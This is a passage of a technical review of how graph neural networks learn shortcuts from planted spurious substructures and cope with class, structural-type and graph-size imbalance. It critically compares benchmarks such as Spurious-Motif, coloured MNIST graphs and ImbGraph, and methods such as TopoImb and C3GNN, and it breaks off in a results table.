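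The formula from Bechler-Speicher and colleagues suggests why the mean behaves this way. In a linear layer, adding up every node's neighbours gives the degree-weighted total $\sum_i \deg(i)\, x_i$, which doesn't depend on which nodes are adjacent once their degrees are fixed. Away from the border of a grid, every node has four neighbours, so a chain of three nodes contributes the same amount to the total as three scattered nodes of the same colours. A network with a nonlinear layer can tell them apart, but it could fit this training set without doing so. If the connected motif decides the label, checking only whether its colours occur is a shortcut, and that shortcut exists even in perfectly balanced data.

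Kumar and Ramaswamy proved that attention weights move towards the connected motif. The proof covers a one-layer GCN, motifs in which one node is adjacent to all the others, and classes of about equal size, so it does not show whether the preference holds when classes are imbalanced. The experimental results were also less consistent outside the grids. When they planted coloured motifs in real molecules and proteins, attention still labelled more than 99% of the graphs with scattered nodes negative. The mean readout labelled 86% of them positive on one molecular dataset but only about 30% on the other two, and the maximum readout labelled nearly all the proteins positive and none of the molecules.

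Results about imbalance in node classification need more care, because the examples are nodes in one connected graph. Wang, Zhu and colleagues proved two such results. According to their theorem on gradient dominance, the gradient from minority nodes is smaller than that from majority nodes by a factor equal to the imbalance ratio. The full proof is in an earlier version of the paper, *GraphSB* (Zhu, Rui and Wang, 2025), and the factor there comes from the class counts alone. The same counting argument applies at the start of training on 450 inactive and 50 active molecules, so the conclusion holds there too, although the theorem itself covers only node classification.

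The paper's other result is that the average vectors of the two classes move closer together with every layer, because minority nodes receive most of their messages from majority nodes. In its numerical example, with ten majority nodes for every minority node, the distance shrinks to about 31% of its previous value at each layer. This result does not apply to graph classification, because the molecules in a dataset have no edges between them, so an active molecule never receives messages from an inactive one.

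## What happens when a misleading substructure is planted in the data?

Fazla and Hashemi's condition depends on the strengths of the deciding feature and the shortcut, which nobody can determine from a set of real molecules. Experimenters avoid this by building the graphs themselves. They pick a deciding substructure for each graph, join an irrelevant one to it, and choose how often each irrelevant type accompanies each label. They then train an ordinary network and test it on an unbiased test set, where the pairing is random. Repeating this with stronger correlations shows how much the shortcut lowers accuracy, provided that nothing else changes between training and test. Spurious-Motif, a popular dataset of this kind, does not meet this requirement because its test graphs are also much larger than its training graphs.

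### Digits on coloured backgrounds

In *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) built graphs from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave each digit its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1. They divided every picture into at most 75 patches of neighbouring pixels and made each patch a node, with its position and average colour as features. Edges join nearby patches. The digit's shape determines the label, and the background colour is the shortcut.

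The bias degree is the share of each class's pictures that are deliberately given that class's colour. At a bias degree of 0.9, 90% of the 0s have a red background and the other 10% have a colour picked at random. If the random pick can land on red, with a one in ten chance, 91% of the 0s end up red and the aligned fraction α is 0.91. About 900 of the 10,000 training graphs then have a colour assigned to a different digit. There are about 1,800 at a bias degree of 0.8 and about 450 at 0.95.

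Fan and colleagues trained a GCN, a GIN and a GCNII, each with four layers. GCNII is a variant of GCN designed for very deep networks, and it feeds each node's initial vector back in at every layer. The first three rows of the table give average accuracy over four runs on unbiased test sets. The last two rows are calculated for a rule that uses only the colour.

| | Bias degree 0.8 | Bias degree 0.9 | Bias degree 0.95 |
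|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 50.4% | 29.0% | 13.5% |
| GIN | 57.8% | 36.8% | 16.0% |
| GCNII | 69.7% | 57.7% | 41.0% |
| Colour rule, unbiased test set | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Colour rule, test set with the training bias | 82% | 91% | 95.5% |

The digits themselves are not too hard for such networks. In *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, Sui, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained four-layer networks on MNIST graphs without the planted colours, and reached 90.5% with a GCN and 96.5% with a GIN. They used 55,000 training graphs instead of 10,000, so the comparison is rough, but a smaller training set could hardly explain a score of 13.5%. It also could not explain why accuracy changes with the bias degree, because the training set was the same size at every degree.

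A test set with the same bias as the training set hides almost all of this fall. At a bias degree of 0.95, a classifier that reads every digit correctly scores 100% on such a test set, and one that looks only at the colour scores 95.5%. The difference is 4.5 points, compared with 90 points on the unbiased test set. The colour rule's score on biased data also rises with the bias degree. Fan and colleagues found that the trained networks' accuracy on biased test sets rose in the same way and stayed close to the bias degree, while their accuracy on unbiased test sets collapsed. Someone who had split a single biased dataset at random would have concluded that the networks trained at 0.95 were the best.

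The GCN's results on the biased test set show that it learned something, even though its score of 13.5% on the unbiased set is close to the 10% that guessing gives on ten classes. A network that guesses would score about 10% on both sets, but the GCN did far better on the biased one, so it must have classified most graphs with a matching colour correctly. If it got all of them right, they account for 10 of the 13.5 points, because they make up 10% of the unbiased test set. The other 3.5 points come from the 90% of graphs with a misleading colour, which gives an accuracy of about 4% on those graphs, worse than guessing. The same calculation gives 21% at a bias degree of 0.9 and 45% at 0.8, so at those levels the GCN used the digit's shape as well.

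GCNII held up best, and its depth cannot be the reason. Perhaps reusing the initial vectors preserves the details of individual patches, which a GCN blurs by averaging each node with its neighbours. Fan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also tested the networks on digits with new background colours. Accuracy fell further, even though a new colour has no learned link to a wrong digit. At a bias degree of 0.8, the GCN dropped from 50.4% to 36.9% and GCNII from 69.7% to 53.5%. Part of the drop comes from losing the 10% of graphs whose colour happened to match. Some of the new colours are also close to the old ones (cyan is in both lists), so they could still mislead the networks. Unfamiliar inputs may also lower a network's accuracy whether or not a shortcut is involved.

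Two further datasets cast some doubt on the idea that a network relies more on the shortcut when the deciding feature is harder. Fan and colleagues built them in the same way from pictures of clothing and of Japanese hiragana characters, and rated the digits as easy, the clothing as medium and the characters as hard. When the bias degree rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the GCN's accuracy fell by 37 points on the digits, but only 16 on the clothing (from 63.6% to 47.7%) and 18 on the characters (from 38.5% to 20.7%). This may be because garments differ in how much of the picture they fill, which even a network that averages everything can detect. If so, reliance on the shortcut depends on how easily a particular network can extract the deciding feature, and how hard the task seems to a person is a poor guide to that.

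The planted cue in all three datasets is a node feature, which a network can detect without message passing. In a molecule, a misleading substructure is more likely to be an arrangement of atoms and bonds, which may be harder for a network to extract than a colour.

### When the shape of the graph is the cue

Sui and colleagues planted a structural cue. Each of their graphs contains one of four small motifs (house, cycle, grid or diamond), which determines the label. They attached the motif to a much larger base graph, either a tree or a Barabási–Albert graph (a random graph in which new nodes link mostly to nodes that already have many links). They then added 10% more edges at random. The graphs have 230 to 247 nodes, so a five-node house makes up only about 2% of the nodes.

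The bias level $b$ in this dataset is the share of house graphs that have a tree as their base:

$$b = \frac{\text{houses on trees}}{\text{all houses}}.$$

In each of the other three classes, the share with a tree is $1-b$. At $b = 0.5$, trees are uncorrelated with the class. At $b = 0.9$, trees indicate a house, and at $b = 0.1$, Barabási–Albert graphs indicate one. The training and validation sets have the same bias, and the test set is unbiased.

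With 2,000 graphs per class, $b = 0.9$ gives 1,800 houses on trees and 200 graphs of each other motif on trees. A tree therefore means a house in 1,800 of 2,400 cases, or 75%. But the other base is shared almost equally among cycles, grids and diamonds. The best rule that uses only the base predicts "house" for trees and any one of the other three classes for the rest, which is correct for 3,600 of the 8,000 graphs, or 45%. This is a much weaker shortcut than the coloured backgrounds, and the networks lost much less accuracy:

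| | $b$ = 0.1 | $b$ = 0.3 | $b$ = 0.5 | $b$ = 0.7 | $b$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone, training data | 45% | 35% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| GCN, unbiased test set | 84.9% | 89.4% | 90.9% | 90.3% | 86.0% |
| GAT, unbiased test set | 84.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 87.6% |
| GIN, unbiased test set | 87.5% | 93.9% | 96.7% | 94.9% | 89.6% |

GAT, a graph attention network, learns how much weight to give each neighbour's message. All three networks lost between 5 and 9 points at the extremes. The base doesn't distinguish cycles, grids and diamonds from one another, so a network has to learn to recognise motifs to fit the training data, and it can then use that ability on houses too. The coloured backgrounds, in contrast, identify every class.

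The mistakes confirm that the base caused the loss of accuracy. When the GCN misclassified a motif on a tree, it mostly predicted "house", while its mistakes on Barabási–Albert graphs were spread over the other three classes. If the GCN simply had trouble recognising motifs, its mistakes would not differ between the two bases.

Sui and colleagues also remark that the networks with the highest accuracy on unbiased data lost the most. GIN did lose more than GCN (7.1 points against 4.9 at $b = 0.9$), but it started higher, so it had more accuracy to lose, and it remained the most accurate of the three networks at every bias level in the table. Three networks are weak evidence for a general trade-off, and in the coloured digits GIN was ahead of GCN at every bias degree.

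An attention readout had steered a GCN towards the connected motif in Kumar and Ramaswamy's grids, but attention did not solve the problem in this dataset. A network with an attention readout fell from 97.3% without bias to 91.5% at $b = 0.9$ and 87.2% at $b = 0.1$, much like GIN. SuperGAT, a more elaborate relative of GAT, fell from 96.1% to 82.8% at $b = 0.9$. Attention may have helped less here because the base is tied to the label. Counting colours was enough to fit Kumar and Ramaswamy's training grids, but no other part of those grids was tied to the label.

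The node features in this dataset also carry the structural cue, because they encode each node's degree. Unlike trees, Barabási–Albert graphs have a few nodes with very many neighbours, so the readout can distinguish the two bases from the node features alone, just as it can distinguish red from green.

### Spurious-Motif

The node features in Spurious-Motif are random numbers, so they cannot give the base away. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, built it from three motifs (cycle, house and crane) and three bases (tree, ladder and wheel). The motif $C$ decides the label. Each motif has one base $S$ that usually accompanies it in the training set, and the bias $b$ sets how often:

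$$P(S) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } S \text{ is the base that matches } C,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-b}{2} & \text{for each of the other two bases.}\end{cases}$$

At $b = 1/3$ all pairings are equally likely, and the base carries no information. At $b = 0.9$ the base alone predicts 90% of the training labels. The number 0.9 therefore has a different meaning in each of the three designs:

| Dataset | No correlation at | Meaning of 0.9 | Cue alone, training | Cue alone, unbiased test |
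|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0 | 90% of each class get its colour, the rest a random one | 91% | 10% |
| Sui and colleagues' motifs | 0.5 | 90% of houses and 10% of other motifs are on trees | 45% | 25% |
| Spurious-Motif | 1/3 | 90% of each class have its matching base | 90% | 33% |

A result "at bias 0.9" from one dataset is therefore not comparable with a result at 0.9 from another.

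Wu and colleagues used 9,000 graphs for training, 3,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing. Their plain network, trained only to minimise the average loss, scored 43.0% on the test set without bias, 39.7% at $b = 0.5$, 38.9% at $b = 0.7$ and 33.6% at $b = 0.9$. Guessing gives 33.3%. The 9-point drop removed nearly all of the network's advantage over guessing, though it is smaller than the drop on the coloured digits.

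Even without any bias, the network misclassified more than half of the test graphs, so the correlation cannot explain these errors. Wu and colleagues included test graphs with large bases to widen the gap between training and test data. The average test graph has 88.7 nodes, compared with 25.4 for the average training graph. A five-node house therefore takes up about 20% of the average training graph but less than 6% of the average test graph. Because the network used a mean readout, the motif is more diluted in the test graphs.

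A change in graph size alone can lower accuracy this much. Niv and Rabin (2025), in *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities*, tested the effect of size separately on GOOD-Motif, a benchmark of 30,000 similar graphs with three classes. Their GIN with a virtual node, an extra node linked to all the others, correctly classified 90.9% of new graphs when their sizes were like those in training and 37.2% when they were not. Most of the errors in Spurious-Motif may therefore come from the larger test graphs, with the planted correlation causing only the further decline from 43.0% to 33.6%.

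It is also unclear what the network had learned at $b = 0.9$. It may have relied on the base, or the large graphs may have made its predictions arbitrary. A rule that uses only the base scores 33.3% on the unbiased test set, the same as guessing. For the coloured digits, high scores on biased test sets ruled out guessing, but Wu and colleagues report no accuracy on biased graphs. The decline in accuracy as $b$ rises favours the first explanation, because the test graphs were equally large at every bias level.

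If anything, the procedure understates the effect of the correlation, because Wu and colleagues stopped training when accuracy stopped improving on an unbiased validation set. This favours the version of the network that depends least on the base. Someone with only biased data could not choose a stopping point this way.

Adding structural information to the network's input made the bias more harmful. Wu and colleagues tested a graph substructure network (GSN), which adds information about small patterns around each node to the node's features. Without bias, it scored 43.2%, about the same as the plain network. At $b = 0.5$, its score had already fallen to 34.7%, five percentage points below the plain network. Wu and colleagues do not explain this, but the added features describe the base as well as the motif, so they may have made the shortcut easier to learn.

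*Introducing Expertise Logic into Graph Representation Learning from A Causal Perspective* (2023) creates an easier test set from Spurious-Motif by removing both the bias and the large graphs, so an improvement on it could come from either change. To isolate the effect of the correlation, one would keep the bias in the training set and test on unbiased graphs of the original size.

### Reruns with newer networks

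Spurious-Motif is still in use. *ProtoGDA* (2026) includes a biased and an unbiased version, with 3,000 graphs each, to test methods that adapt a classifier to a new dataset. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, used the original 18,000 graphs to test explanation feedback. They started from GSAT, an attention-based method that learns a weight for every edge and classifies the weighted graph. With GIN as the underlying network, GSAT scored 52.7% at $b = 0.5$, 49.1% at 0.7 and 44.2% at 0.9. With the type of network that Wu and colleagues had used, it scored 42.6%, 45.8% and 41.3%, so the scores did not fall steadily as $b$ rose.

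The choice of network thus made a difference of about 10 points at $b = 0.5$, more than raising the bias to 0.9 did with either network. Repeated runs of the GIN version varied by 3 to 6 points (one standard deviation), and Cai and colleagues averaged only four runs. The decline from 52.7% to 44.2% is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

In *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) attached two deciding motifs to each base instead of one. A GIN with ordinary training then reached an accuracy of 53.5% at $b = 0.4$, 52.6% at 0.6 and 56.8% at 0.9, so accuracy did not fall as the correlation became stronger. This fits the theory that the relative strength of the two features matters. The GIN had a sum readout, so if both motifs are of the same kind, the second doubles the motif's contribution to the graph vector. In Fazla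 and Hashemi's linear model, doubling a feature quadruples its strength. However, the standard deviation at $b = 0.9$ was 8 points, large enough to hide a decline as big as the one Wu and colleagues found between 0.5 and 0.9.

Yao and colleagues also report results on two versions of GOOD-Motif. In one, the correlation between base and label changes from training to test, and plain training reached 81.4%. In the other, the test graphs have a type of base that never occurred in training, and plain training reached 68.7%. Unfamiliar bases therefore hurt performance more than the changed correlation did, at least at the correlation strengths this benchmark uses.

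The distinction matters for results on graph transformers, in which every node can exchange information with every other node in a single layer. Niv and Rabin compared a pure transformer, a hybrid called GPS that combines attention with message passing, and the GIN with a virtual node. All three had ordinary training:

| Test data | GIN with virtual node | Pure transformer | GPS hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
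| Motifs, familiar bases | 92.9% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Motifs, new base | 47.2% | 92.5% | 92.2% |
| Digits, familiar colours | 78.8% | 46.4% | 89.3% |
| Digits, new colour | 28.7% | 23.4% | 87.0% |

These large differences do not show that transformers resist shortcuts. Niv and Rabin tested on graphs with bases or colours absent from the training set, and left the relation between graph and label unchanged. In Fan and colleagues' coloured digits, a network could lower its training loss by learning that red means 0. Such a rule would not have lowered the loss on Niv and Rabin's data, so the GIN failed at handling unfamiliar inputs. A transformer that handles a new base well might still learn to predict a house from a tree base if the two usually occur together in training.

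The comparison also involves more than attention, because Niv and Rabin gave the transformers an extra input for each node, the probabilities that a random walk starting there returns after a given number of steps. A three-step walk returns to its starting node with probability 1/4 in a triangle but never in a six-membered ring, so this input distinguishes one six-membered ring from two triangles, which standard message passing can confuse. The extra input may explain part of the transformers' success on motifs. The baseline of 47.2% is also low. Yao and colleagues list 68.7% for plain training on the same kind of test, with a new base, and using that figure as the baseline cuts the transformers' lead by about half.

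None of these reruns trained a graph transformer on data where the base or the colour correlated with the label, so it is still unclear whether transformers are less prone to learning a planted shortcut.

### Equal classes throughout

The classes are equal or nearly equal in size in all three designs. Sui and colleagues generated exactly 2,000 graphs per class. Wu and colleagues drew each motif with equal probability, which gives about 3,000 training graphs per class, usually within a hundred. Fan and colleagues do not list the class sizes of their 10,000 training graphs, but the full MNIST training set is nearly even, with the most common digit about 1.2 times as frequent as the rarest. The declines in accuracy are therefore due to the correlation (and in Spurious-Motif also to graph size), not to class imbalance.

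None of these experiments varies class sizes and correlation strength together. Hackstein and Bender's simulation with tissue images comes closest, but it changed the class sizes while keeping α at 0.9. These studies don't measure the combined effect of scarce classes and planted shortcuts for graphs.

Such an experiment would need some care, because changing the class sizes also changes how well the shortcut predicts the class. In Spurious-Motif at $b = 0.9$ with 3,000 training graphs per class, the base that matches the crane occurs in 2,700 crane graphs and in 150 graphs of each other class, so it indicates a crane 90% of the time. If the cranes are reduced to 300 and $b$ stays the same, the matching base occurs in 270 crane graphs and still in 300 others, so it indicates a crane only 47% of the time. Meanwhile, the number of cranes on a base that does not match falls from 300 to 30, which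 leaves the network with very few examples that count against the shortcut. An experimenter who reported only $b$ and the class sizes could not tell whether a change in accuracy came from the weaker shortcut or from the loss of these counterexamples. Separating the two effects would require a grid of values for $b$ and the class sizes, with separate accuracies for each combination of motif and base.

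## What happens when one structure dominates inside a class?

In the planted datasets, the misleading colour or base had no influence on the label. A network can also fail by relying on a substructure that does determine the label while ignoring others that also determine it. A dataset might again have 500 active and 500 inactive molecules, with motif M in 450 of the active ones and motif M′ in the other 50, where either motif is enough to make a molecule active. The rule "active if M" classifies 950 of the 1,000 molecules correctly, including every inactive one, but misses all 50 that contain M′.

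The rule "active if M" is incomplete, whereas "active if R", based on the irrelevant ring, is spurious. Adding R to an inactive molecule leaves it inactive, so the spurious rule wrongly predicts that it is active. Adding M makes the molecule active, as the incomplete rule predicts. A network that uses R should stop using it, but a network that uses only M should keep using it and also learn M′, so penalising reliance on M during training would do harm.

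The gap has little effect on the usual metrics. "Active if M" has an accuracy of 95%, a mean per-class accuracy of 95% and a macro-F1 of 0.95. If M and M′ were equally common among the active molecules, its mean per-class accuracy would fall to 75%. An unbiased test set does not reveal the gap either, because M is informative wherever it determines the label. The gap shows only in the accuracy for each structural type, which can't be calculated until someone has identified M′.

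The network tends to learn M first because M is more common. When every prediction is 0.5, the gradient on M's weight in the final layer has magnitude 450 × 0.5 = 225, nine times that on the weight of M′. The gradient on M′'s weight persists after the network has learned M, since M doesn't help predict the labels of the 50 molecules with M′, but the network can also reduce this gradient by memorising those molecules. In the description-length account of Marty and colleagues, a network that has learned M needs another 242 bits to specify the labels of the 550 molecules without M. If M′ takes 300 bits to describe, it becomes worth learning only when the dataset reaches about 1,240 molecules.

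### The mutagenicity example

The standard example, NO₂ and NH₂ groups in mutagenic molecules, involves two datasets with similar names. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to MUTAG. According to *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph kernels in chemistry, all 188 MUTAG molecules are nitro compounds, 125 with high mutagenic activity and 63 with little or none. Every molecule therefore contains NO₂, so its presence cannot separate the classes.

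Zhao and colleagues took the two motifs from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), which also calls its dataset MUTAG. But *NICE* (2026), a paper on explanation methods, assigns the NO₂ and NH₂ annotations to Mutagenicity, a set of 4,337 molecules that Kazius, McGuire and Bursi published in 2005. The example makes sense only for this larger set.

Even there, the facts are less tidy. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) gives counts for NO₂ attached to a benzene ring:

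| | With benzene-NO₂ | Without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | 448 | 1,953 | 2,401 |
| Not mutagenic | 83 | 1,853 | 1,936 |

A benzene-NO₂ group is strong evidence of mutagenicity, since 84% of the molecules with it are mutagenic. But only 19% of the mutagenic molecules have it, though counting NO₂ groups attached elsewhere would raise that share somewhat. Labeling a molecule mutagenic only when it has the benzene-NO₂ group is correct for 53% of the dataset, less than the 55% for calling every molecule mutagenic. The mutagenic class has many structural types, and this one does not dominate it. *Feature combination networks for the interpretation of statistical machine learning models* reports that Kazius and colleagues derived 29 substructures associated with mutagenicity.

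It is also doubtful that NH₂ decides the label. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* argues that NH₂ has very little influence, partly because it needs metabolic activation that the original study excluded. That argument relies on the 1991 study behind the 188 molecules, so it may not apply to the larger set. The paper also cites a more relevant finding, that NH₂ hardly correlates with the label in the data it used. A group is also not always enough by itself. *Ising on the Graph* (2024) points out that the annotations often leave out the surrounding atoms, although the effect of a chlorine atom, for instance, depends on them. NO₂ and NH₂ illustrate an incomplete rule, but they are poor evidence of how often real networks learn one.

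### What the error bound leaves out

Zhao and colleagues' method, TopoImb, starts from the mixture model in which each class consists of several clusters, one per structural type. They derive a bound on the error when all types are equally common in the test data. If the scarcest type is at least $r$ times as common as the most common one in training, then

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + 2\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right) + \lambda^*,$$

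where $\lambda^*$ is the lowest combined error that any single network of the given design can reach on both distributions. The middle term is an upper limit on how far the balanced mix of types can differ from the training mix.

At $r = 0.2$, the ratio in their main experiment, this term is 8. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not rule out any possible error rate. Even with the other two terms at zero, the bound is informative only when $r$ is above 2/3.

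The same assumptions give a tighter result. Let $e_k$ be the error on type $k$ and $\tau_k$ that type's share of the training distribution. With $K$ types, every share is at least $r/K$, so

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k \le \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tau_k e_k = \frac{\epsilon_{\text{train}}}{r}.$$

When $r = 0.2$, a training error of 2% can therefore rise to at most 10% on the balanced distribution, and a network with no errors on the training distribution has none on the balanced one. Here $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the expected error over the whole distribution, as in Zhao and colleagues' proof. In practice, a network is trained on a finite sample and may fit the few examples of a scarce type without learning its motif. Neither bound contains the number of graphs, so 50 molecules with M′ out of 1,000 count the same as 50,000 out of a million. The bounds also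 don't depend on how similar the types are or whether the network can tell them apart.

### Learned templates and adversarial weights

Since nobody has labelled the types, TopoImb trains a second network to find them. At each layer, this network combines a node's vector with the sum of its neighbours' vectors and compares the result with $K$ learned vectors, called templates. An additional default template absorbs unusual or uninformative structures. The comparison gives a score $S_{v,k}$ for each template $t_k$, and the node's new vector is a weighted average of the templates:

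$$h_v = \sum_{k=1}^{K+1} \mathrm{softmax}(S_v)_k\, t_k.$$

Nodes with similar surroundings thus get similar vectors. An attention readout combines them into a graph vector, from which a small network computes a raw weight $w'_i$ for graph $i$. In a batch of $b$ graphs, the final weight is

$$w_i = b\,\frac{w'_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{b} w'_j},$$

so the weights average 1, and raising one lowers the others. The classifier minimises a mixture of ordinary and weighted cross-entropy, while the second network adjusts its templates and weights to make the weighted part as large as possible. This contest moves weight to the graphs that the classifier currently gets wrong.

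The weights depend on the classifier's loss rather than on how rare a type is. A rare type that the classifier has not learned gets a high weight, but a mislabelled molecule or a common type that is hard to recognise may get one too. In graph classification, the second network also has to predict the class label as an auxiliary task, so it gets no direct information about which graphs belong to the same type. Zhao and colleagues prove that the classifier ends up with equal error on all types if both networks have enough capacity. However, a network with enough capacity can often fit every training graph without this weighting, and the proof does not cover new graphs.

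### Results on graphs with known types

The synthetic dataset ImbGraph has three classes with two motifs each: grids and ladders; cycles and wheels; and trees and houses. Each motif is attached to a random graph. The description gives class sizes of 500, 300 and 130, and within each class one motif is five times as common as the other. These sizes total 930, but the paper's dataset statistics list 2,997 graphs, so the exact composition is uncertain. Only 5% of the graphs are used for training, so the rarer motif in the smallest class has between one and four training examples, depending on which total is right.

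The table gives the results for a GCN, apparently the paper's standard network. The last column averages accuracy over the six motifs.

| Training method | Macro-F1 | AUROC | Accuracy over types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.5 | 88.7 | 55.1 |
| Oversampling of scarce classes | 48.0 | 90.3 | 47.9 |
| Class reweighting | 47.5 | 89.4 | 48.2 |
| Interpolated minority examples | 55.9 | 74.8 | 48.3 |
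| Focal loss (more weight on hard graphs) | 63.7 | 88.5 | 58.7 |
| TopoImb | 73.9 | 92.2 | 61.6 |

Class reweighting lowered macro-F1 by 21 points but raised AUROC slightly, which suggests that it moved the cutoff between classes and left the ranking intact. With two classes, ideal class weighting multiplies the odds of one class by a constant, which changes the predicted labels near the cutoff but not the order of the scores. With three classes, the order should change only a little. Interpolation lowered AUROC by 14 points, so it damaged the ranking itself.

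A well-placed cutoff, however, should have raised accuracy over types, because every class contributes two motifs to that average regardless of its size. Instead, accuracy over types fell by 7 points. If the cutoff is the explanation, the weights must have moved it too far, so that many graphs from the larger classes got the labels of smaller ones. Dividing each class's predicted probability by its weight and reassigning the labels would test this. Zhao and colleagues report neither this test nor recall for each class, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

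A high AUROC is also weak evidence that a network handles scarce types well. If a network ranked a class's common motif perfectly and its scarce one at random, its AUROC for that class would be 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/2, or about 0.92, which is close to TopoImb's score of 92.2%.

The size of TopoImb's advantage is also uncertain. The paper reports scores in percent, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.12. These would be implausibly small as percentage points, given five runs with so few training graphs. They may instead be fractions, which would mean deviations of 4 to 12 points, and chance could then explain the 5-point gain in macro-F1 over ordinary training.

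The choice of network mattered far more. On the same dataset and with the same imbalance, GIN with ordinary training reached a macro-F1 of 97.4 and an accuracy over types of 97.3. TopoImb raised these to 99.2 and 99.8. GraphSAGE, another common message-passing network, scored close to the GCN, with a macro-F1 of 67.3 under ordinary training and 72.1 with TopoImb. Most of the GCN's errors therefore came from its limited ability to recognise the motifs. TopoImb's second network adds up neighbours as GIN does, but it passes only weights to the classifier, and weights cannot help a classifier distinguish structures that it represents similarly.

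GIN's result may also reflect similarities between the motifs. A ladder is a narrow grid, and a wheel contains a cycle, so learning one motif in each pair could help with recognizing the other. Chemical groups that cause mutations in different ways may have less structure in common. ImbGraph had no version with equally common motifs, so the experiment does not measure how much the imbalance harmed any of the networks.

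On real graphs, Zhao and colleagues tested imbalance between classes and had no labels for structural types. They made the classes unequal by a factor of ten in MUTAG and in Enzymes, a set of 600 proteins in six classes. Five percent of MUTAG is about nine molecules, perhaps one of them from the scarce class. TopoImb raised the GCN's macro-F1 from 54.2 to 62.1 on MUTAG and from 18.5 to 20.7 on Enzymes. With GIN on MUTAG, macro-F1 rose from 68.3 to 79.7 but AUROC only from 91.1 to 91.4. This again looks more like a better cutoff than the model learning to use a neglected substructure.

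The clearest evidence that weights finer than class weights help comes from node classification. Zhao and colleagues attached 166 houses and 33 cycles to one large random graph and labelled nodes by their position. TopoImb raised macro-F1 from 78.1 to 82.1 and accuracy over types from 73.4 to 75.2. A version with adversarial weights for whole classes scored 78.1 and 72.4, and one that computed weights with a GCN instead of templates scored 79.6 and 73.3. During training, scarce and poorly learned types had the largest weights, and the differences between weights shrank as accuracy evened out. On two real networks, one of products and one of publications, TopoImb beat the best rival's macro-F1 by only 0.5 points. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of weighting schemes on whole graphs.

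### Splitting the large classes into clusters

*Cluster-guided Contrastive Class-imbalanced Graph Classification* (Ju, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses structural types to address a different problem, unequal class sizes. Its method, C³GNN, splits each large class into clusters about as big as the smallest class. With 900 inactive and 100 active molecules, it would split the inactive class into about nine clusters and leave the active class whole.

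After a short warm-up, k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, groups the graph vectors of each large class, and the method updates the clusters every ten passes through the data. It creates additional examples by averaging pairs of vectors from the same cluster in random proportions. Training then pulls the vectors of related graphs together. For graph $i$ with vector $z_i$, every other graph $j$ in the batch gets a share of similarity

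$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,z_i \cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i} e^{\,z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ now stands for a constant that controls how sharply the shares separate similar from dissimilar vectors. The loss within clusters is the average of $-\log q_{ij}$ over the graphs $j$ in the same cluster as $i$, so it falls as their shares grow. A companion loss pulls $z_i$ towards graphs of the same class in other clusters, relative to graphs of other classes.

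Ju and colleagues trained on imbalanced versions of six datasets and tested on balanced ones, with GraphSAGE as the underlying network. C³GNN had the highest accuracy in all twelve comparisons, beating the best rival by 0.2 to 4.5 points. On graphs made from handwritten digits, where the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, it reached 73.6%, compared with 63.5% for plain GraphSAGE and 72.0% for the best rival.

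In the ablations, replacing the contrastive losses with ordinary training lowered C³GNN's score by 1.7 to 3.5 points. Keeping the initial clusters throughout training lowered it by 0.2 to 1.3 points, and leaving out the averaged examples lowered it by 0.1 to 2.2. No ablation removed only the clusters. The closest comparison is with supervised contrastive learning, a rival method that pulls together all the graphs in a class, which scored 1.9 to 7.6 points below C³GNN at the milder imbalance. The clusters probably help, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

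It is unclear whether the clusters match structural types. Ju and colleagues show eight digit graphs in which different clusters contain different styles of writing a 3 or a 7, but they report no accuracy by type. Clusters of equal size cannot match types of very unequal size. If a class has 450 molecules with M and 50 with M′, and the smallest class has 50 molecules, the method forms about ten clusters. At best, one holds the M′ molecules and the other nine divide the M molecules arbitrarily. The M′ cluster would then count as much as any other, which is what a scarce type needs. But the clustering uses vectors from the network, so it can isolate M′ only if those vectors already reflect its presence. A scarce type inside the smallest class gets no cluster of its own.

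### Imbalance in graph size

Much of the later work on structural imbalance concerns graph size instead of motifs. In IGL-Bench, Qin and colleagues measure the imbalance by dividing the average size of the largest 20% of graphs by that of the rest. In *SamGoG*, Wang, Ding and Xie (2025) treat size and class imbalance as separate problems and report average accuracy gains of 4.13% for size imbalance and 5.07% for class imbalance.

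The large graphs are called the head, and the small ones, about 80% of the total, are called the tail. Networks often do worse on the small graphs even though they are more numerous, so a shortage of examples cannot be the reason. Small graphs may each contain less evidence. Liu and colleagues' SOLT-GNN therefore learns which structures tend to occur together in large graphs and uses this to supplement the vectors of small ones. Qin, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Size-imbalanced Learning with Energy-guided Structural Smoothing*, argue that it favours a predefined group of small graphs, which harms overall performance. Their method, SIMBA, links similar graphs of any size, passes information between them, and reweights them.

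*Dynamic Memory-enhanced Pattern Relevance Prediction for Long-tailed Graph Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMPRP, which uses several small networks to supplement the vectors of small graphs, and compares it with these methods. The table shows accuracy on D&D, a protein dataset, and Frankenstein, a molecular dataset.

| | D&D, large | D&D, small | Frankenstein, large | Frankenstein, small |
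|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 84.3% | 66.3% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| SOLT-GNN | 79.3% | 73.9% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
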